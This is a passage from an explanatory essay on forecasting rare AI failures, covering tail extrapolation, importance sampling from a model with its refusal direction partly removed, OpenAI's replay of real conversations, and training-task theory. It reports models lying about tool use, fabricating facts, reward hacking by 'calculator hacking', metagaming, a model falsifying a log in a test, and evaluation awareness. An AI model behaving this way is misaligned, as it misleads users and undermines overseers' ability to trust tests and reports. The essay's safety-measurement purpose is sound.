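They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. Their choice was the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Anthropic's summary reports only the 79% accuracy in cases where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, and those cases can be identified only in hindsight.

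In all these tests, the number of queries increased by less than three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand evaluation queries to a billion uses would be an increase of six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would require the kind of large test that the method is meant to avoid. They also drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test the method under distribution shift.

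Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that had been marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

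The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Random variation in the top few scores usually makes it too high. If the tail of the scores curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of input that is missing from the evaluation set, the forecast tends to be too low. Better statistics can reduce the first two errors but can't fix the third if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

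Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment, and fine-tune the model until forecasts from the evaluation set match results in the mock deployment. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3. However, the rare inputs have to appear in the training set, so the method presumably offers little protection against kinds of input that nobody has collected.

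### Sampling from a less safe model

To measure a query's elicitation probability when the bad output could take many forms, researchers have to sample and judge thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a small sample can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (a trick to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%.

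To measure such probabilities more cheaply, they used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the chance of rare events. They sampled from a less safe version of the model and then corrected for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, and the two P's are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to that answer.

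Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples, the original would probably produce no harmful answers, while the unsafe version would produce about 50. If each of those 50 answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original is then 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches its true rate.

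Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version without retraining. They compared the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction in that activity associated with refusing, and partly removed it. If the resulting model differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate, so they blended the two models' token probabilities or let the unsafe model write only the start of an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

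Their method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it could not confirm estimates much smaller than that. For example, their method put the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply with one request for help in demeaning someone at 5 in a trillion, which is far too small to check this way. After a harmless-looking rewording, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000, which is within the range they could check. Rewording other requests could also change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

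They also predicted the worst case on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, divided at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both the evaluation set and the "unseen" set. F also came directly from the observed risks, with no extrapolated tail, so the formula assigns zero probability to a query riskier than any already measured.

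The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on an AI judge, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models giving single answers without extended reasoning. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They use the network's internal activity to repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

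Other researchers focus their tests on the inputs most likely to cause errors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. The errors clustered heavily around certain values. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning which values caused errors and sampling them more often, the researchers reduced the number of model runs they needed by a factor of up to 156, though in some cases by less than four. But they had to observe failures before they could learn where they clustered, and they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. The error rates they estimated were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, well above the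 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" refers to.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without access to the model's weights. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a fairly long response, they keep those prompts and vary them slightly, and one in ten of the new set might produce a much longer response. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10. They could estimate the chance of extremely long responses with as few as 200 prompts.

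This works because length comes in degrees. An agent either deletes a server or doesn't, so it is harder to see what the intermediate stages would be. The prompts were also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in deployment. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations, so its inputs are much more realistic, but OpenAI points out that it loses precision when errors are very rare.

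### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling only works if researchers can find some examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether researchers could use a network's internal activity to estimate the probability of an output that nobody had managed to produce. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but anyone who knows how the hash works can estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

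Their experiments used three very small language models, and the rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of any use.

The main internal method records the network's final activity on each input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real records, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the rare token. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling beat both. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and a developer worried about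 a single token could block it, so the experiments did not closely resemble a real safety problem.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain some of the errors. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. The internal method tended to give estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. They developed another internal method, which climbs towards the event in stages, and tested it on models of the same small sizes. Whether it was better depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

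p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under that rule, the older method could win because its mistakes were on the cautious side. When both kinds of error cost about the same, the new method was usually better.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit group where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to do without test inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer of a network changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some more complicated statistics. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using the computing power needed for about 5,700 ordinary samples. But these were simple, untrained networks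 with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights, and they leave that problem open. Another paper from the same year, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### A theory of tails is not a theory of models

Extreme-value theory is a real theory with testable forecasts, but it describes how the largest values in a sample behave and applies equally to river levels or insurance claims. It doesn't explain how a model's training affects its errors or why a particular query nearly produced a dangerous answer.

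Developers can use the method from Jones and colleagues to forecast how the worst case of a known behaviour will grow as they receive more queries of the same kind. This could help them decide whether a model that behaved well with 10,000 trial users is ready for a million. The researchers also suggest updating the forecast during deployment to reflect what users actually send.

Someone must choose the behaviour before making the forecast, because an elicitation probability is the probability of a particular kind of output. A team that measured how often an agent gave out dangerous chemical instructions would learn nothing about its tendency to delete files. The method therefore cannot forecast a kind of error that the team did not think to measure, however many queries it runs. Evaluation awareness could also make all the measured probabilities too low, which would lower the line fitted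 to them.

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the readings to work out how cold it is further down. This is reasonable if the pattern continues, but a hot spring on the lake bed would break the pattern, and no reading near the surface would reveal the spring.

Suppose one query in 10 million is of an unusual kind on which a model makes a severe error half the time. A set of 1,000 random evaluation queries has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a query, and if it includes none, a line fitted to the results would look the same as if the problem did not exist. At a billion uses a day, the model would make about 50 severe errors daily. A tester who had reason to suspect that kind of query could write ten examples and would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure.

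## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue conversations that users began with an older one. OpenAI published the method in June 2026, in the paper by Williams and colleagues and a shorter announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It does not require an explanation of why models fail, and it is the strongest purely empirical forecast that a developer has published. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

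Old conversations are probably the most realistic tests a chatbot developer has, because real users wrote them for their own purposes.

### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
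3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. **Freeze the forecasts.** The developer fixes a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model applies it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders measure the new model's real replies.

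If the graders found harassment in 30 of 200,000 regenerated replies, the forecast would be 15 per 100,000. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. To judge those nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering.

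The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than a month by then, although the team did not look at the results until the next day. The team therefore made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome, but too late for a developer to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

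Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was a naive baseline, in which each rate stays the same as under the previous model. The second was a set of hard prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in launch decisions, but they covered only nine categories of disallowed content.

### Forecasting the direction of change

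Across the three model changes, 13 of the rates that the hard prompts covered rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the hard prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

This is a good result, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly and the hard prompts predicted two. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the hard prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the hard prompts 7 of 10. When Williams and colleagues included the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The Decoder's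 news report, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, gives the 92% figure but omits the comparison with unchanged rates, which went less well.

### Forecasting the rates

The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" means the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
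|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools, which includes inventing search results, was very good. The rate tripled, so a forecast of no change would have been far off.

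Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Any forecaster who knows roughly which misbehaviours are common will get a high correlation, because some are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is also a factor of about 1.5 for both. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, compared with seven for the old rates, but its worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about five for the old rates.

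In the registered test, the simulation did not beat the naive baseline. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66; if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time). The scoring rule gives common errors the most weight, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out the good one for lying about tools. If the forecast for fabricated facts had matched the old rate, the simulation would have scored better on average.

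The simulation narrowly beat the hard prompts, with more accurate forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The hard prompts were not a very strong baseline, because the researchers converted their results into forecast rates by fitting a line through the results of just three earlier models in each category. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

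Even this narrow win is less secure than it looks from the p-value. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against hard prompts). The April forecasts at first seemed to beat the hard prompts easily (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in its hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it improved them. The team also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues report all of this and say that the final result against hard prompts is not confirmatory.

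The simulation seems most useful for warning of large changes. Its forecast was closer than the naive baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer who sees a forecast of a large change before release has to decide whether the model has really changed or the simulation is wrong.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking shows how difficult that decision can be. In this behaviour, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web, so a user might believe it had looked up an answer that it had only calculated. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning reward through a shortcut that the developer didn't intend.

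Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, down from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate rose to 35.2.

A forecast like this can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the messages were the same as in deployment, so any large gap between the regenerated and real rates of misbehaviour had to come from the environment. This gap explained most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast and in most of the other badly wrong forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

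They suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, which may be why it was affected so badly.

Before a release, a developer can run the same check on the current model by replaying that model's own conversations and comparing the replayed rates with the real ones. Forecasts would deserve less trust in categories where the gap is large. Some uncertainty would remain because rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may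 explain some of the weekly variation. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The team also registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, or 1 in 35,000. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none.

The calculation assumes that the audit will catch any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this is one retrospective success, which showed that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before release. That is encouraging, because nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance or write a test for it. However, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was presumably among the easiest to find. The threshold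 is also high for severe errors, since a behaviour just below it would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only when it recognises it is being tested, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because they contain few of the usual signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

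Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the chain of thought for statements about being tested for alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). They also searched it for metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

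| Source | Identified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

On all three measures, the replays were much closer to real use than the tests were. In this comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue another model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

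The chain of thought may also omit what a model has recognised. In March 2026, OpenAI described a test in which its o3 model could falsify a log. After the later stages of training, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders.

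Evaluation awareness remained common in late 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from tools that read the network's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

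Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, and a wrong explanation had the opposite effect to a correct one. A recognisable test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, which strengthens the case for realistic inputs.

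Realistic inputs help only if graders recognise misbehaviour, and graders need to read the model's reasoning to recognise some kinds. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, a simulation could reproduce a model's behaviour accurately and still undercount its deceptions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use private ChatGPT conversations, but they can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations.

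The forecasts were informative but rough. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

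GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in deployment, even though people wrote the messages more than a year before that model existed. Old inputs can therefore reveal a new failure if the cause lies in the model and ordinary requests can trigger it. They are much less useful when the failure depends on a new way of using models. Forecast errors for the six categories most related to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

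Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. One possible explanation is that models that make many ordinary mistakes are also more likely to do something dangerous. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that ordinary mistakes may largely determine Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes errors.

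### Where there is nothing to replay

A developer can replay only the kinds of conversation that have already taken place. If a company lets its chatbot make bank payments for the first time, none of the old conversations will contain a payment. People may also give a more capable model harder or more sensitive work. The successful forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from a fairly stable product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Their main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mistake in any of these could be serious.

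Like any method that relies on random sampling, replaying conversations cannot measure very rare errors. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but that would not help if the old conversations contained nothing that could trigger the failure.

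Long agent tasks are difficult to replay even when records exist. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services.

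They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using a separate model to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. With all this help, the simulated version fooled that model 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the help. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The team then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but did not publish a comparison with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

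These replays covered only the last turn of each task, but some failures develop over many actions that each look acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing its staff's use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents. It then wrote tests based on the failures it had observed, and concluded that a useful evaluation has to match real tasks in length as well as content.

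## Forecasts from the task a model was trained on

The training-task theory starts from the task a model was trained on, so researchers can use it to forecast errors even when they have no old conversations to replay. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out the theory in *Embers of Autoregression* and called it the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. Autoregression means next-word prediction.

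McCoy and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food. Anyone who knew how the two birds feed could have predicted this. Similarly, a language model spends most of its training predicting text from the internet, and they use this fact to forecast the bias towards probable text already seen in GPT-4's letter counting. They argue that tests borrowed from human psychology could miss this bias, because people may not share it.

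### Deriving the forecast

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "code" becomes "pbqr" and "come" becomes "pbzr". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so perfect decoding would not require information about how common different sentences are.

A language model, however, produces a probable continuation of its input. Bayes' rule splits the probability of an answer into two parts:

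P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of this coded message if the proposed answer were correct. The second, the prior, is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, ignoring the coded message. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero, so the prior makes no difference. A network that has learned the cipher from examples will probably give some wrong answers a likelihood slightly above zero, in which case the prior also affects the result.

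Suppose the correct answer is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", an odd sentence that McCoy and colleagues made by changing one word of an ordinary one. The model has learned rot-13 imperfectly, so it gives "pbqr" a likelihood of 0.9 if the original word was "code" and 0.01 if it was "come". In this sentence, "come" might be 500 times as probable as "code". The two words then score:

come: 0.01 × 500 = 5

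code: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The model would assign "come" a probability of about 85%, although the cipher rules it out. If more training on rot-13 reduced the 0.01 to 0.0001, that probability would fall to about 5%.

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network performs this calculation. Their argument belongs to Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes rather than how. They derive three predictions from it:

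- **Output probability.** Models will be more accurate when the right answer is probable text.
- **Task probability.** Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex. They have seen fewer examples of the rare tasks, so their likelihoods are less accurate.
- **Input probability.** Models will sometimes do better on probable inputs. This effect should be weaker, because networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

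### Tests on eleven tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a person could do by following a simple procedure. They varied the probability of the answer by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They varied the probability of the task by comparing common and rare versions of it. In Pig Latin, for example, some people add "-way" to words that begin with a vowel, while a few add "-hay".

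The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, probable or common | Accuracy, improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Moving "a", "an" and "the" back into place | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Forming a word from initial letters | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
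| Task | Sorting words from A to Z, or from Z to A | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Joining the first letters of words, or the second | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Computing 9/5 × x + 32, or 7/5 × x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The formula 9/5 × x + 32 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Sorting numbers served as a control. In C4, a large collection of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. The theory therefore predicts a large gap in accuracy between the two orders for words and little or none for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

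In counting tasks, the obvious rival forecast is that longer lists are harder. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the right number appears in C4 and 0.70 with the length of the list, so the theory did better, but only moderately. Accuracy was also much higher for other common numbers than for their neighbours, as it was for 30 compared with 29.

The theory also predicted what some of the wrong answers would be. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence and encoded the result in rot-13, both models decoded it as the ordinary sentence more often than as the correct one. GPT-4, for example, changed "owl" to "own" and "otters" to "others". Such errors are hard to notice because the wrong answer reads better than the right one. A nurse would have the same difficulty noticing that a model had changed an unusual drug dose to a common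 one, although these experiments did not test anything so serious.

GPT-4 decoded only about half of the messages with a shift of 13, which did not fit the prediction because that shift is by far the most common in C4. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The larger pattern was as predicted, since GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 of the rarer shifts. These include a shift of 2, which should be no harder to decode than a shift of 3 but on which GPT-4 scored only 2%.

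*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested. All three came out after the predictions were in print, so the theorists could not have fitted the theory to these models' errors. Output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. In one, Gemini decoded none of the ciphers, so its accuracy could not drop on less probable outputs. In the other, Claude 3 formed common and rare words from initials about equally well. Input probability made little or no difference on most tasks. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where all five models did much better with more probable names. This also fits the theory, because a model cannot work out a birthday from a name.

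### The retest on o1

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues gave some of the same tasks to OpenAI's o1. This was a more demanding test because next-word prediction was not the only important part of o1's training. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason step by step before answering.

Output probability still affected o1's accuracy. In the cipher task, it ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. This 45-point gap was, if anything, wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was far more accurate overall. On all four tasks in this part of the study, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

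The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared with o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the original five pairs of tasks. Since many of these scores were close to 100%, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists to sort in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, and ciphers with improbable messages. It did better on the common version of both harder tasks. The rare version also sometimes took more tokens. For example, o1 scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. On three of the five original pairs, the two versions took almost the same number of tokens.

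Making the test harder after it showed no effect was reasonable here, though such a change can look like an attempt to rescue the theory. When a model makes almost no errors, researchers cannot tell where its errors concentrate. But the need for a harder test also means that the theory would have predicted o1's performance on the original tasks poorly.

### Ciphers and rare programming languages

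*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a large effect in GPT-4o, tested in December 2024. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every message made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. With the rarer shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English messages and 32% of the nonsense ones. Each figure is based on only 25 messages, and most of the other models tested could hardly decode anything.

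*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It tested 18 models by showing them three examples of a cipher and asking them to decode a new message. A version of GPT-4o scored 38% on rot-13 and 3% on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. But o1 scored 60% on rot-13 and 79% on Atbash, even though rot-13 is presumably more common online. The comparison is imperfect because the models had to work out the rule from the examples and the two ciphers may differ in difficulty.

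Evidence for newer models comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems to solve in different programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with several attempts and error messages. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python and between 11 and about 2,000 for each of the obscure languages.

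The theory predicts this direction, but the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so rarity is probably not the only cause. Rarity also did not predict which languages would be hardest. The best result was in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, compared with 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, which has 125 projects, but some solved a few in Shakespeare, which has 11.

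A few months later, the difficulty had almost vanished for the strongest systems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let coding agents edit files and run their programs before submitting them. Across four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models often wrote a Python program to generate the code. When the researchers prohibited this, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

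The rare task was therefore still hard for the models themselves, but the agents had turned most of it into a common one. A forecaster who knew only how the models were trained would have expected the agents to fail far more often than they did. Weaker agents did not benefit in the same way. Kimi K2.5 had similar tools and solved 11.3%.

These programming experiments varied the task but not the probability of the answer. The results on output probability for o1 and GPT-4o come from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. It is reasonable to expect some effect in a current model on tasks that are difficult for it, but the older results give little idea of how large the effect would be.

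### Direction without size

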